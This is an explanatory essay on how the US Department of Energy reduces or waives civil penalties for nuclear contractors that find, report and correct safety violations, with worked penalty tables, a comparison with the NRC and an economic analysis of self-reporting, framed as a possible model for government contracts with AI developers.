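# Credit for self-reported violations in nuclear safety enforcement, and what it suggests for contracts with AI developers

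## Why the US government fines its own nuclear contractors

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons plants, a group of national laboratories, and the cleanup of sites contaminated by decades of weapons production. Companies and universities run the sites under contract, and DOE's own staff do little of the work. DOE can fine a contractor that breaks a nuclear safety rule. It reduces the fine, and sometimes cancels it, when the contractor found, reported and corrected the violation itself.

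DOE has done this since the mid-1990s, and its decisions form a long public record. That record is relevant to how a government that buys artificial intelligence (AI) systems could get developers to disclose dangerous capabilities and safety failures, which developers will usually see before the government does.

### A customer that is also the regulator

The contractor system dates from the Second World War, when the Army's Manhattan Engineer District hired private firms for the atomic bomb project. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over after the war, continued to use contractors. In the late 1980s the University of California ran the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories, the University of Chicago ran Argonne, and the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia.

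Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and divided its work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulation of commercial power plants, whose owners and customers are outside the agency. Another new agency took over the government's own sites, and DOE replaced it in 1977.

DOE is therefore both customer and regulator to the same firm. It pays for the work and wants it finished, but it also writes the safety rules and punishes breaches. The *Safety and Security Enforcement Process Overview* (2021), DOE's guide to how it handles violations, describes regulatory enforcement as one of several means it has, as owner or lessor of the facilities, to make contractors work safely. The NRC, by contrast, has no contract with a power company through which to enforce safety, and no production schedule of its own to protect.

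### The indemnity

The fines came with a much larger protection for contractors. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the government indemnifies them, which means it promises to cover their liability to the public for a nuclear accident. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), a study written for a group of energy contractors, traces this indemnity to agreements that firms negotiated with the Manhattan District in the 1940s. Those agreements varied and had gaps. In 1956 a Westinghouse vice president, Charles Weaver, told Congress that the company's indemnities for naval nuclear work depended on available funds and did not cover its suppliers. Congress also worried that a large accident could bankrupt the company responsible and leave injured people with nobody to collect from.

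Commercial reactor operators have a different arrangement under the same law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act*, each plant site carries $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident each of the 94 covered reactors could owe up to $158 million more, or about $166 million with a surcharge. The total is roughly $16.1 billion, which the industry pays. For DOE's contractors, the government itself acts as the insurer. Its coverage was $500 million per accident before 1988, rose to about $7.3 billion that year and $10 billion in 2005, and reached about $12.7 billion by 2013. The law requires an inflation adjustment at least every five years, and DOE announced one in the *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023).

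The coverage extends to subcontractors and suppliers, and it applies even if the contractor's gross negligence or willful misconduct caused the accident. In its *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), DOE recommended that the coverage "remain unchanged and undiminished." Payments so far have been small compared with the ceiling. They came to about $1.5 million up to the late 1980s, according to Brown, though DOE later settled one lawsuit over its Fernald site in Ohio for about $78 million.

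### The bargain of 1988

By the mid-1980s DOE and its contractors faced severe criticism over environmental and safety problems at aging plants, and the indemnity was due to expire in 1987. Environmental groups asked why a company whose negligence caused an accident should bear none of the cost. Senator Howard Metzenbaum and several House members wanted DOE to recover its payouts from contractors at fault, a right called subrogation.

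Contractors strongly opposed this. They argued that courts cannot reliably separate one degree of negligence from another, so every accident would end in litigation, and several said they would stop working for the government. DOE mostly sided with them. Contractors also could not have bought insurance against the new risk, since the nuclear insurance pools in 1987 called the prospect of a market for it "very remote indeed."

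The contractors' threat to leave was partly tested when DOE's authority to sign new indemnities lapsed on August 1, 1987. The lapse lasted just over a year. The University of California still renewed its contracts for all three laboratories, with a weaker indemnity under another statute, and two other contractors also renewed. General Electric refused a project on those terms, so at least one large firm meant what it said. Because the others still had some indemnity, their renewals are poor evidence of what they would have done with none.

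Civil penalties were the compromise. In 1986 Senator Jay Rockefeller offered an early version that would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million, but only after an accident or a precautionary evacuation that resulted from gross negligence or willful misconduct. Contractors protested a much broader version in April 1987, and the Secretary of Energy warned that DOE might recommend a veto. The committee's chairman, Senator Bennett Johnston, conceded that he had not known what profits the contractors earned, and the committee wrote a milder version. The Senate adopted that version by 94 votes to 0 in March 1988 and set aside Metzenbaum's recovery right by 53 to 41 the same day.

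The Price-Anderson Amendments Act of 1988 made the indemnity mandatory for DOE contractors whose work carries a risk of public liability. In return, it made them and their subcontractors and suppliers subject to civil penalties of up to $100,000 for each violation of a DOE nuclear safety rule, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. Congress exempted the operators of nine named laboratories from these penalties, but ended the exemption for new contracts in 2005. Under the Act, a director, officer or employee who knowingly and willfully breaks a nuclear safety rule can also go to prison for up to two years, or five for a repeat offense, but only if the violation caused a nuclear incident or would have caused one if undetected.

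A right to recover payouts matters only after an accident, when everyone knows something went wrong. Congress chose fines instead, which DOE can impose for a broken rule even if no one was hurt. To do so, DOE has to find out about the violation. Congress also let the Secretary of Energy "compromise, modify or remit" a penalty. That provision is still in the U.S. Code, and it lets DOE reduce the fine for a contractor that reports its own violation.

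### From the statute to a working rule

DOE took five years to write the procedures. It published a notice of inquiry in September 1989, proposing a system adapted in part from the NRC's treatment of commercial plants. It then issued a proposed rule in December 1991, held a public hearing in January 1992, and published a clarification that May. The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Procedural Rules for DOE Nuclear Activities* (1993), appeared on August 17, 1993. Lawyers cite it by its place in the Code of Federal Regulations, 10 CFR Part 820. An appendix sets out DOE's enforcement policy, including the reductions for self-reporting.

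Seventeen parties commented on the 1991 proposal, most of them contractors or their attorneys. Their main complaint was that the meaning of "nuclear safety" was unclear. Some wanted it confined to rules about the control of radiation itself. DOE kept the broad definition because a lapse in record keeping or quality assurance can contribute to a series of events that ends in a radiation exposure, even if the lapse threatens nobody directly. It also said the critics had paid too little attention to a limit already in its proposal. DOE would impose civil penalties only for violations of published regulations, of formal compliance orders, and of the plans that either of them explicitly requires. It could still enforce its many internal orders, but only through the contract.

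Enforcement started slowly under that limit because DOE had published few such regulations. *Update on the Enforcement Regime of the Price Anderson Amendments Act* (Person, 2004), a Washington lawyer's review of the early cases, dates the first enforcement proceedings to 1995. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized DOE for having enforceable rules in only two of eleven areas of nuclear safety. DOE widened its main safety regulation in 2001.

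### Two ways to take a contractor's money

Besides fining a contractor, the Department of Energy (DOE) can reduce the fee it pays the contractor, which is the contractor's profit under the contract, when performance is poor. In 1993 DOE described this approach as "carrot and stick," with incentives in the contract for good work and penalties for violations. But it stressed that Congress had made the penalties "separate and apart from contractual award fees."

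A contracting officer, acting for DOE as a customer, can reduce a contractor's fee under the terms of the contract. To impose a civil penalty, DOE acts as a regulator under a statute and must give the contractor formal notice and a right to a hearing, and prove the violation. DOE can do both for a nuclear safety violation, but its enforcement office will consider lowering or dropping the fine if a fee reduction of similar size clearly concerns the same violation. For ordinary worker safety violations, which a separate rule covers, DOE must choose one or the other.

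A contractor may worry more about losing its fee than about being fined. Under an interim rule that DOE issued in December 2003, the most serious failures to protect workers could cost a contractor between 26 and 100 percent of its fee, and Person pointed out that the rule applied even to laboratories that were then exempt from civil penalties. A violation can also hurt a company's past-performance rating, which counts when it bids for its next federal contract. A contractor that earns a lower fine by reporting itself has no guarantee that its fee or rating will be spared.

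### Who investigates and who signs

Civil penalty cases start in the Department of Energy (DOE)'s Office of Enforcement. It was called the Office of Price-Anderson Enforcement until it took on worker safety and classified information after a reorganization in late 2006, according to DOE's *Enforcement Process Overview* (2007). It is now part of the Office of Enterprise Assessments. DOE describes it as independent of the offices that make policy and run programs.

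The office's enforcement officers read the reports that contractors file, recommend cases, conduct interviews on site and draft the findings. If the Director of Enforcement concludes that a violation probably occurred, the Director signs a Preliminary Notice of Violation, which cites the rule and proposes a penalty. The contractor has 30 days to answer. If it contests the notice and DOE is not persuaded, DOE issues a Final Notice of Violation. The contractor can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge or go to court, though few do. The two sides can settle at any stage.

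Nuclear weapons sites belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside DOE. The Office of Enforcement still investigates there, but its Director only makes a recommendation, and the NNSA Administrator decides whether to issue the notice of violation and signs it. For all contractors, including NNSA's, the Director signs enforcement letters, which warn or commend a contractor without a penalty. For naval propulsion work, the Code of Federal Regulations gives the Director's role to the Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors.

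The regulator is only partly separate from the customer. Even at sites outside NNSA, managers in the program and field offices comment on draft notices. They know the site and can correct factual mistakes, but they also need the contractor to get the work done. The Director also consults the Secretary before acting on the most serious violations. At an NNSA site, the official who signs the penalty heads the organization the contractor works for.

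### Who learns of a violation first

The Department of Energy (DOE) has to find out about a violation before it can act on it, and the contractor almost always knows first because its employees do the work, keep the records and check the equipment. DOE wrote in 2021 that contractors are "in the best position to identify and promptly correct noncompliances," meaning conditions that do not meet a DOE regulatory requirement.

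Many of the violations in the early cases that Person reviewed would have been hard to see from outside. Staff at one site had not performed required weld inspections on uranium processing equipment, respirator training had lapsed at another, and a supplier to the Idaho laboratory had falsified records. DOE sometimes finds problems before the contractor does, as its Oak Ridge office did with many of those in one 2003 case. Sometimes an accident reveals the violation, when it is too late to prevent the harm. DOE calls this a self-disclosing event, and three fires over two and a half years at a plant in Tennessee were an example.

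Employees can also reveal problems if they are willing to risk reprisal. DOE decided in 1993 that punishing a worker for raising a nuclear safety concern could itself be a nuclear safety violation, and in 2019 Congress added penalties for such reprisals to the statute.

A contractor that expects the full fine for everything it reports has a reason to report little, and perhaps to look less carefully for violations. DOE requires contractors to report certain security incidents, but for nuclear safety they choose whether to enter a noncompliance in its database, the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS). To encourage reporting, DOE offers mitigation: it can reduce the fine by up to half if the contractor finds and reports the violation, and reduce it further if the contractor corrects it. DOE also considers prompt reporting when deciding whether to open an investigation, so a contractor that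 reports early may never receive a notice of violation.

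## How DOE prices a violation that the contractor reports

Suppose an auditor at a DOE contractor finds that a crew has been violating its radiation work permit, which sets protective clothing, monitoring and other conditions for a job near radioactive material. No one received an unusual dose, and DOE does not know about the violation. The contractor could pay anything from nothing to several million dollars, depending on how widespread the problem is, what the contractor does over the next few weeks, and how DOE's enforcement staff judge both.

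### From an audit finding to a report

The contractor first has to decide whether a finding is a noncompliance, since audits turn up many problems that break no DOE rule. In DOE's *Safety and Security Enforcement Coordinator Handbook* (2021), a companion to its process guide, the Office of Enforcement advises each contractor to appoint a coordinator to oversee this screening. The coordinator should draw on audit findings, injury reports, operations logs, employee concerns and subcontractors' records. For each noncompliance, the contractor should record the rule involved and how it discovered the problem.

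The coordinator then decides whether to record the violation in the NTS or in the contractor's own tracking system. DOE sets thresholds so that the potentially more serious cases go to the NTS. Some thresholds depend on an event, such as a fire in a nuclear facility, a radiation dose above DOE's limits, the loss of a control meant to prevent an accidental chain reaction, or a near miss. Such an event belongs in the NTS only if the contractor also finds a violation of a nuclear safety rule.

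DOE also asks contractors to report certain problems even when no event has occurred. These include programmatic problems, which are weaknesses in management controls that call for broad correction, and repetitive problems, which an earlier correction should have prevented. They also include intentional violations and confirmed reprisals against workers who raised nuclear safety concerns.

One crew's lapse on one job would normally fall below these thresholds. Permit violations across several divisions or facilities would meet them, and DOE gives this as an example of a programmatic problem. If the contractor had dealt with the same lapse a year earlier, the new one would probably count as repetitive. If a worker had signed for a radiation survey that nobody carried out, DOE would expect a report even if the survey was unimportant, because it treats falsifying a record as serious in itself.

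DOE generally considers a report prompt if the contractor files it within 20 calendar days of determining that a noncompliance exists. The initial report can be short, since DOE does not expect a full investigation by then. DOE does not issue a Notice of Violation based solely on that initial description. DOE also tells contractors not to decide whether to report based only on their own view of the problem's significance or on a guess about whether DOE would investigate.

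The 20 days run from the contractor's determination, which may come well after the auditor first saw the problem. A contractor could therefore gain time by screening slowly. DOE's enforcement policy limits this somewhat by giving reporting credit only to contractors that act promptly "upon discovery." For reprisals, DOE has set a firmer starting point, which is when an authoritative body, such as the Department of Labor or the contractor's own employee concerns program, first decides that retaliation occurred. A contractor that waits for the result of an appeal loses any credit for timely reporting.

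When a noncompliance falls below the thresholds, the contractor can record it in its own system, and DOE counts that as reporting. The Department of Energy's enforcement policy (Appendix A to Part 820) requires that DOE have access to the system and that the entry identify the item as a noncompliance with a nuclear safety requirement. If DOE later finds that the contractor significantly mischaracterized the facts and their importance for safety, it gives no credit for the entry. This keeps small lapses out of the national database, but the contractor makes the first judgment about which lapses are small.

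### Voluntary reports and compulsory ones

DOE also requires contractors to report certain events to a separate database, the Occurrence Reporting and Processing System. An occurrence report describes what happened. In an NTS report, the contractor adds which rules it broke and how it will correct the problem. It is supposed to list every noncompliance connected with the event, including those that did not cause it. Many events therefore lead to both a compulsory occurrence report and a voluntary NTS report.

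A contractor cannot hide a fire in a nuclear facility by not reporting it in the NTS. Enforcement officers regularly read occurrence reports, DOE's own inspection results, press reports, workers' allegations, and letters from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at defense nuclear sites. DOE staff at each site are also supposed to tell the Office of Enforcement about noncompliances that seem to meet the NTS thresholds but that the contractor declined to report. A contractor that doesn't report such an event therefore gives up credit while keeping little from DOE. The decision to report matters more for something like the permit problem, where there was no event and DOE may have no other way to find out.

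Reporting is also only partly voluntary. In its enforcement policy, DOE refers to a separate duty to notify it of information that reasonably indicates that a facility fails to comply with a nuclear safety requirement or has a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. Read literally, that duty covers much of what contractors report voluntarily. Failing to make a required report is a violation, and DOE sets its severity by the importance of what the contractor should have reported. Giving DOE incomplete or inaccurate information is also a violation. A contractor can choose not to use the Noncompliance Tracking System (NTS), but it takes a large risk if it doesn't tell DOE about a serious violation it knows of.

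### What DOE does with the report

The Office of Enforcement assigns each NTS report to an enforcement officer, who considers whether the contractor may have broken a rule and how much the possible violation matters for safety. The officer often talks to the contractor and to DOE staff at the site, and may ask for the contractor's analysis of the causes.

Most reports should not lead to an investigation, because the Department of Energy generally investigates only potential noncompliances that are substantially more significant than those typically reported. For nuclear safety, it considers the actual or potential harm and how badly the contractor had weakened the barriers meant to prevent an accident or the features meant to protect people if one happened. It will typically issue a prompt notice of investigation for a radiation dose above the legal limit, significant contamination outside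 the site, a willful violation that puts safety at risk, or a safety-significant repeat of a problem that already led to an enforcement action.

Less serious cases can also lead to an investigation if managers knew about the problem, it lasted a long time, or DOE or another outside body discovered it. A contractor that finds the problem first removes one of these reasons. This may be worth more to the contractor than a lower fine, since avoiding an investigation also avoids its expense and publicity. DOE posts each notice of investigation on its website until the case ends.

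If DOE decides not to investigate, it tracks the report until the contractor finishes its corrective actions. DOE staff at the site check the work and recommend closure, and the Office of Enforcement then closes the report. The permit problem would probably end this way if the contractor handled it well and no one was harmed.

DOE can instead send an enforcement letter, which carries no penalty. It might do this if the permit problem was not serious enough for a Notice of Violation but suggested that something worse could follow. DOE says its contract managers should not penalize a contractor merely for receiving such a letter, although they may still act on the underlying problem.

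A contractor under investigation can ask to settle through a consent order. The Department of Energy (DOE) expects the contractor to have a record of finding and reporting noncompliances before events or outsiders revealed them. Responding energetically to the latest problem may reduce a fine, but it is not enough to get a settlement. DOE generally refuses to settle cases that involve a death, serious physical harm, retaliation against a worker or a willful violation. A contractor that settles does not have to admit that it broke a rule. DOE bases the payment on the penalty it would have imposed, which it may lower as a reward for settling early.

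Settling can save the contractor money in another way. If a case ends in a fine, federal law generally bars DOE from reimbursing what the contractor spent on the proceeding. In a settlement, DOE can agree to reimburse up to 80 percent of those costs. To qualify, the contractor must have promptly reported all the underlying noncompliances and asked to settle within 30 days of receiving the notice of investigation, among other conditions.

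DOE aims to decide within 60 days of discovery whether to investigate. It then allows 150 days for the investigation and another 150 to reach an outcome, so a full case should take about a year. Few cases get that far. Holman and Miller, who headed DOE's enforcement offices for worker safety and nuclear safety, counted 15 closed cases in fiscal 2024. Eight ended in preliminary notices of violation, five in enforcement letters and two in settlements. Those figures include worker safety and information security cases, so fewer than 15 concerned nuclear safety.

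### The base penalty

If DOE issues a Notice of Violation, it assigns each violation one of three severity levels. Level I covers violations that harmed the public or workers, or had a high potential to. Level II covers a significant lack of attention or carelessness that could lead to harm if uncorrected. Level III covers violations that are less serious but more than minor. Permit violations across several facilities, with no one hurt, could plausibly fall in Level II.

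DOE bases the levels on danger and also on how long the violation lasted, whether the contractor had warning of it, and whether the contractor acted deliberately. A senior manager's involvement can raise the level, but a lack of involvement by managers never lowers it, because DOE does not want to reward executives for staying out of safety matters.

The base penalty for a Level I violation is 100 percent of the legal maximum for one violation on one day. It is 50 percent for Level II and 10 percent for Level III. The maximum has been $262,614 since December 27, 2024. DOE rounds it down to $262,000, so the base amounts in its *Civil Penalty Tables* are $262,000, $131,000 and $26,200.

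Agencies normally raise penalty amounts for inflation every January, but they did not in 2026. A government shutdown had prevented the Bureau of Labor Statistics from producing the October 2025 price data that the law requires for the calculation. Vought (2026), the White House budget director, told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep their 2025 levels. DOE's procedures have not changed recently either, and in June 2026 the department was still publishing its January 2021 process guide.

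The number of violations DOE cites can affect the penalty as much as their level. Three related Level II violations carry base penalties totaling $393,000 if DOE cites them separately, but $131,000 if it groups them as a single Level II problem. DOE may group violations to reward a contractor that was unusually aggressive in finding and correcting them. It may also group several minor violations to show that together they amount to something serious, and then assign a higher level. The percentages don't reflect these choices, which give the enforcement staff a great deal of discretion.

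The penalty can also grow with the length of the violation, since the maximum applies to each day. DOE usually starts from the amount for a single day, even if the violation lasted for months. It considers counting more days for the most significant longstanding or recurring problems, particularly if the contractor had substantial opportunities to find them. Under DOE's enforcement policy, the department may treat each day as a separate violation if the contractor knew or should have known of the problem and had the opportunity to report and correct it but did not.

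### Credit for finding it and credit for fixing it

DOE can take up to 50 percent off the base penalty if the contractor identified the violation and promptly reported it. It considers how easy the violation was to find, how many earlier chances the contractor missed, and how complete the report was. The contractor gets no reduction if it delays the report, or if it fails to take the immediate steps needed to comply with the rule again or make the facility safe. DOE normally gives no credit for self-identification if it had to push the contractor into reporting.

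The Department of Energy's policy is not entirely consistent about missed chances to find a violation earlier. In one passage, DOE says it will normally reduce the penalty when a contractor's self-monitoring finds a noncompliance, "regardless of whether prior opportunities existed." In the next, it lists the age and number of those opportunities among the things it will consider. The two passages are compatible if missed chances affect the size of the reduction but do not rule it out. A contractor that finds a five-year-old violation could then expect some credit, but could not be sure how much.

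DOE can lower or raise the base penalty by up to 50 percent based on the contractor's corrective action. It looks for an explanation of why the violation happened, a check for similar problems elsewhere, a plan to prevent it from happening again, and a later review of whether the plan worked. Under DOE's guideline, a contractor should typically finish analyzing the causes and developing corrective actions within 45 days of identifying the noncompliance, though some complex cases may take longer.

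In the permit example, retraining one crew would earn the contractor little credit. It would also need to find out why supervisors let the crew ignore the permit and whether other crews did the same. It would not normally get full credit if DOE had to tell it to look at the other facilities, or if the problem had happened before, because a recurrence suggests that its earlier correction failed.

The contractor might not have to pay for this work itself. The federal law that limits reimbursement for enforcement proceedings does not apply to corrective actions, on the reasoning that the contractor would have had to take them anyway. DOE could therefore pay for the correction and also halve the fine because the correction was good. This gives contractors a strong reason to correct violations thoroughly, but it makes the fine a poor measure of what the violation cost the public.

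DOE also cannot fine a contractor more than the legal maximum per violation per day. The base penalty for a Level I violation is already the maximum, so poor corrective action cannot raise it, though it can cancel a reduction for reporting. DOE can impose a larger fine for a Level I problem only by counting more violations or more days.

### When an accident reveals the violation

Now suppose no auditor found the permit problem. A worker inhales radioactive material, and the contractor's investigation shows that an unclear permit led the worker to use protective clothing improperly. The contractor reports the noncompliance to DOE the next day.

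Prompt reporting will probably not earn the contractor credit for identification, because this is a self-disclosing event. The Department of Energy uses a very similar case as an example in its policy. The main test is whether the contractor could reasonably have found the underlying noncompliance before the event. It might have found the unclear permit through an independent assessment or by encouraging workers to question instructions that made no sense. Other missed opportunities include routine testing, a supplier's notice about faulty equipment, and an obvious trend in readings.

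DOE could make an exception to this rule if the contractor's procedures were adequate and its staff generally followed them. It could decide that the contractor could not reasonably have been expected to find the single breach of procedure that led to the accident, and might then reduce the penalty.

DOE has this rule because it wants contractors to look for problems before anyone gets hurt. An accident would reveal many violations without any effort by the contractor, so credit for reporting them afterward would do little to encourage audits. But DOE applies the rule with hindsight. After an accident, an unclear permit looks like something a careful auditor would have noticed, and a contractor may find it hard to show otherwise. DOE does refuse credit, as it did in a case involving a crane at its Portsmouth site in Ohio.

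### When DOE can drop the penalty

The two reductions can bring a fine down to zero, but DOE can also decide not to impose one in the first place. Under the Department of Energy's policy, it may do so if the case meets four conditions:

1. The contractor promptly identified the violation and reported it before DOE learned of it.
2. The violation was not willful, and the contractor's correction of an earlier violation could not reasonably have been expected to prevent it.
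3. On discovering the violation, the contractor took prompt and appropriate action to correct it, or began to.
4. The contractor has taken, or has agreed to take, action that satisfies DOE to prevent the violation and its underlying causes from recurring.

A case that meets all four can still end in a Notice of Violation without a fine. Under its 2021 process guide, DOE can drop the enforcement proceeding altogether only if the noncompliance is also neither serious nor potentially serious, and the contractor has shown that its system for finding, reporting and correcting problems works.

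DOE says that it "may refrain" from a penalty when a contractor meets these conditions, but it keeps the right to impose one whenever it thinks the circumstances justify it. A contractor deciding whether to report can therefore estimate its credit from the policy and past cases, but cannot be sure of receiving it.

DOE makes separate allowances for old problems. It may waive the penalty for a past mistake in design or installation if the contractor found it through a formal search and routine checks were unlikely to reveal it. If the contractor has no reasonable connection to the violation, for example because a predecessor built the facility, DOE will not issue a notice as long as the contractor promptly reports and fixes the problem. Without that protection, a company taking over an old weapons plant would have good reason not to look for violations left by its predecessor.

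DOE's double role as customer and regulator also affects the penalty. DOE may reduce or cancel a fine if one of its own officials told the contractor to take the action that broke the rule, but only if someone recorded the instruction in writing at the time. It does not accept lack of money as an excuse. A contractor that cannot afford to comply must ask for an exemption or, if it does not qualify for one, work with DOE to change or stop the activity.

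### One violation at four prices

The table shows how these rules apply to the same Level II violation in four situations. The base penalty is $131,000, so each full adjustment of 50 percent is $65,500. All rows assume one violation and, except for the last, one day.

| Situation | Identification and reporting | Corrective action | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor finds it, reports it and corrects it thoroughly | −$65,500 | −$65,500 | $0 |
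| The contractor finds it and reports it, but corrects it badly | −$65,500 | +$65,500 | $131,000 |
| An event reveals it, and the contractor then corrects it thoroughly | No credit | −$65,500 | $65,500 |
| The contractor knows about it and conceals it for 30 days | No credit | No adjustment | Up to $3.93 million |

DOE calls self-identification "possibly the single most important factor" in reducing a penalty, but corrective action can change the penalty more. Self-identification can lower the base penalty by up to 50 percent, while corrective action can lower or raise it by up to 50 percent. A contractor that reports a violation but corrects it badly can therefore pay twice as much as one that waits for an accident and then corrects the problem thoroughly, even though the program's main aim is early reporting.

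The accident would probably cost more than the table suggests. Actual harm could move the violation to Level I, which has a base fine of $262,000, and a thorough correction would then reduce the fine only to $131,000. DOE would also be much more likely to investigate.

If the contractor reported the permit problem but let the crew keep working the same way, it would lose its reporting credit because it had not taken immediate steps to comply. DOE could also raise the penalty for poor corrective action, and with the full increase the fine would be $196,500. If the correction was merely adequate, DOE would neither lower nor raise the penalty for it, and a contractor with full reporting credit would pay $65,500.

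The $3.93 million for concealment is the most DOE could charge for 30 days at the Level II base amount of $131,000 a day. DOE might well count fewer days, since it chooses the number to match the seriousness of the case. But deliberate concealment could lead DOE to raise the violation to Level I, and 30 days at that level would cost $7.86 million. DOE could also refer a knowing and willful violation to the Justice Department for prosecution.

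The largest difference in the table is therefore between concealing a known violation and doing almost anything else. The difference between finding a violation and never looking for it is much smaller: $65,500 for a Level II violation corrected equally well in both cases. The likelihood that DOE would discover the violation anyway also affects whether that difference is enough to make a firm look for violations or report what it finds.

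### How the NRC does it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose system DOE partly copied, also gives separate credit for identification and for corrective action. The NRC (2026) revised its enforcement policy effective February 27, 2026, for the first time since January 2023. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025), the revision clarifies how the NRC applies credit for identification and for prompt and comprehensive correction when it calculates a penalty.

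DOE can grant part of a reduction, but the NRC grants each credit in full or not at all. When the NRC considers both credits, a company that earns both normally pays nothing, and a company that earns one pays the base penalty. A company that earns neither can pay 200 percent of the base, compared with 150 percent at DOE. The main difference is for companies that do only half of what the regulator wants. If an accident reveals a violation and the company then corrects it thoroughly, DOE could halve the fine, while the NRC would normally charge the full base amount. The NRC's method is easier to predict, but DOE can distinguish between a good correction and an excellent one.

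The NRC's maximum penalty is also higher, at $372,240 per violation per day, which the NRC (2026) left unchanged when the 2026 inflation adjustment did not go ahead. The NRC also uses its formal powers more often, with 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). These totals are not directly comparable with DOE's eight notices in fiscal 2024, because the NRC regulates far more organizations and its count includes actions against individuals.

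The NRC normally treats a violation as "non-cited" if it is Severity Level IV, the lowest of four levels, or is linked to a "green" finding, a reactor inspection finding of very low safety significance. The inspector records the violation and briefly describes the company's corrective action, and the NRC imposes no fine. DOE leaves comparable lapses in the contractor's own tracking system, or closes them with a note in the NTS. The NRC's inspection reports are generally public, but people need the Office of Enforcement's permission to use the NTS, so outsiders can see much less of what DOE's contractors report about themselves.

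## When a firm gains by reporting itself

A contractor that finds a violation DOE does not know about can report it and take a sure loss, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Economists began to model this choice closely in the early 1990s, mostly with polluters in mind. They started from a rule that Gary Becker proposed in 1968, which *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen 1998) summarizes as setting the penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a spill does $1 million of harm and the regulator catches one spiller in ten, the fine should be $10 million. A company deciding whether to take precautions then faces an expected fine equal to the harm a spill would do.

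Becker's rule leaves all detection to the regulator. Kaplow and Shavell, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), and Arun Malik, in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993), independently asked what changes when offenders can report their own violations. *Effective Enforcement of a Transferable Emissions Permit System with Self-Reporting Requirement*, a later study of pollution permits, notes that both found self-reporting can save the regulator monitoring costs.

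### The reporting condition

In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. The regulator examines a fraction p of them and charges each offender it finds a fine of s, so an offender who keeps quiet expects to pay p × s. The regulator also offers a smaller fine, r, to anyone who confesses first. An offender who cares only about the average cost will confess if:

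r ≤ p × s

Suppose a regulator oversees 1,000 firms, of which 200 have broken a rule. The fine is $1 million and the regulator inspects one firm in ten, so a violator expects to pay $100,000. If the regulator now charges $100,000 to any firm that reports itself, all 200 have reason to report. Inspectors can then check one in ten of the remaining 800 firms, which takes 80 inspections instead of 100. Breaking the rule still costs a firm $100,000 on average, so no additional firm has a reason to break it.

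A real company has more to lose than the fine. Disclosure can cost it fee, a good performance rating, staff time and reputation. With those added, it reports if:

reduced fine + other costs of disclosure < detection probability × full cost of getting caught

Some of the other costs, such as lost fee, fall on the company whether it reports the violation or DOE discovers it. They still discourage reporting, because a company that conceals the violation avoids them unless DOE finds out.

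If the fine is the only cost, a 50 percent credit makes reporting cheaper only when the company is more likely than not to be caught. Reporting costs it half the fine, while staying silent costs it p times the fine on average, where p is the chance of detection. More generally, Kaplow and Shavell show that the discount must be at least 1 − p of the full fine. A company with a 10 percent chance of detection needs a 90 percent discount, and one with an 80 percent chance needs only 20 percent. Kaplow and Shavell thought penalty reductions in practice were often too small for this reason.

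DOE reduces a penalty by at most 50 percent for self-reporting. Any further reduction depends largely on corrective action that the contractor has yet to complete when it decides whether to report.

The same reasoning supports a smaller discount when the authorities are already likely to discover the violation. Kaplow and Shavell argue that a suspect who confesses right after a crime, when the police have little evidence, should get a large reduction, while one who confesses after the police have built a case should get a small one. DOE's refusal to give identification credit after a self-disclosing event fits this reasoning well, since the event has already made detection nearly certain.

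The detection probability in the condition is the company's own estimate. The actual chance of detection depends on how often DOE looks and how often it notices a violation when it does. If DOE reviews a facility's radiation permits one year in three, and a review catches a given lapse 30 percent of the time, the chance of detection in a year is 10 percent. Companies can overestimate or underestimate this chance. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some offenders stay silent because they underestimate the risk, while Cohen cites survey evidence that small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated the chance that the government would monitor them. A company that dislikes risk will also report somewhat more readily than the condition implies, because reporting replaces an uncertain cost with a known one.

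### A worked example with a lost fee

Suppose a contractor commits a Level II violation with a base penalty of $131,000 and expects full credit for reporting and correcting it. If it reports, it would pay no fine but would lose $402,570 of its fee (a figure from the Portsmouth crane case), which it would lose however DOE learned of the violation. If it conceals the violation for 30 days and DOE finds out, DOE charges the base penalty for every day, for a total of $3.93 million, or $4,332,570 with the lost fee.

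Reporting therefore costs $402,570. If the detection probability is 10 percent, concealment costs about $433,000 on average, so reporting is cheaper. At 5 percent, concealment is cheaper, at about $217,000. The two options cost the same at a detection probability of 9.3 percent.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Cost of reporting | Cost if DOE detects concealment | Contractor reports if detection probability is above |
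|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $402,570 | $4,332,570 | 9.3% |
| Full credit for reporting, none for correction | $468,070 | $4,332,570 | 10.8% |
| DOE counts 10 days | $402,570 | $1,712,570 | 23.5% |
| DOE counts one day | $402,570 | $533,570 | 75.4% |
| DOE raises the concealed violation to Level I | $402,570 | $8,262,570 | 4.9% |
| DOE takes half as much fee from a contractor that reports | $201,285 | $4,332,570 | 4.6% |

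The number of days DOE counts matters much more here than the credit for correction. A contractor that expected DOE to count its usual single day would gain by reporting only if it thought detection was at least about 75 percent likely. DOE would probably count more days for deliberate concealment, but the contractor has to guess how many. The table also leaves out the risk of prosecution.

The lost fee matters as much as the number of days. Without it, a contractor with both credits would pay nothing, and reporting would be the cheaper choice however likely detection was. A different official decides the fee, so a contractor that reports itself can still lose over $400,000 even if DOE's enforcement office cancels the whole fine.

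### What the regulator gets from a report

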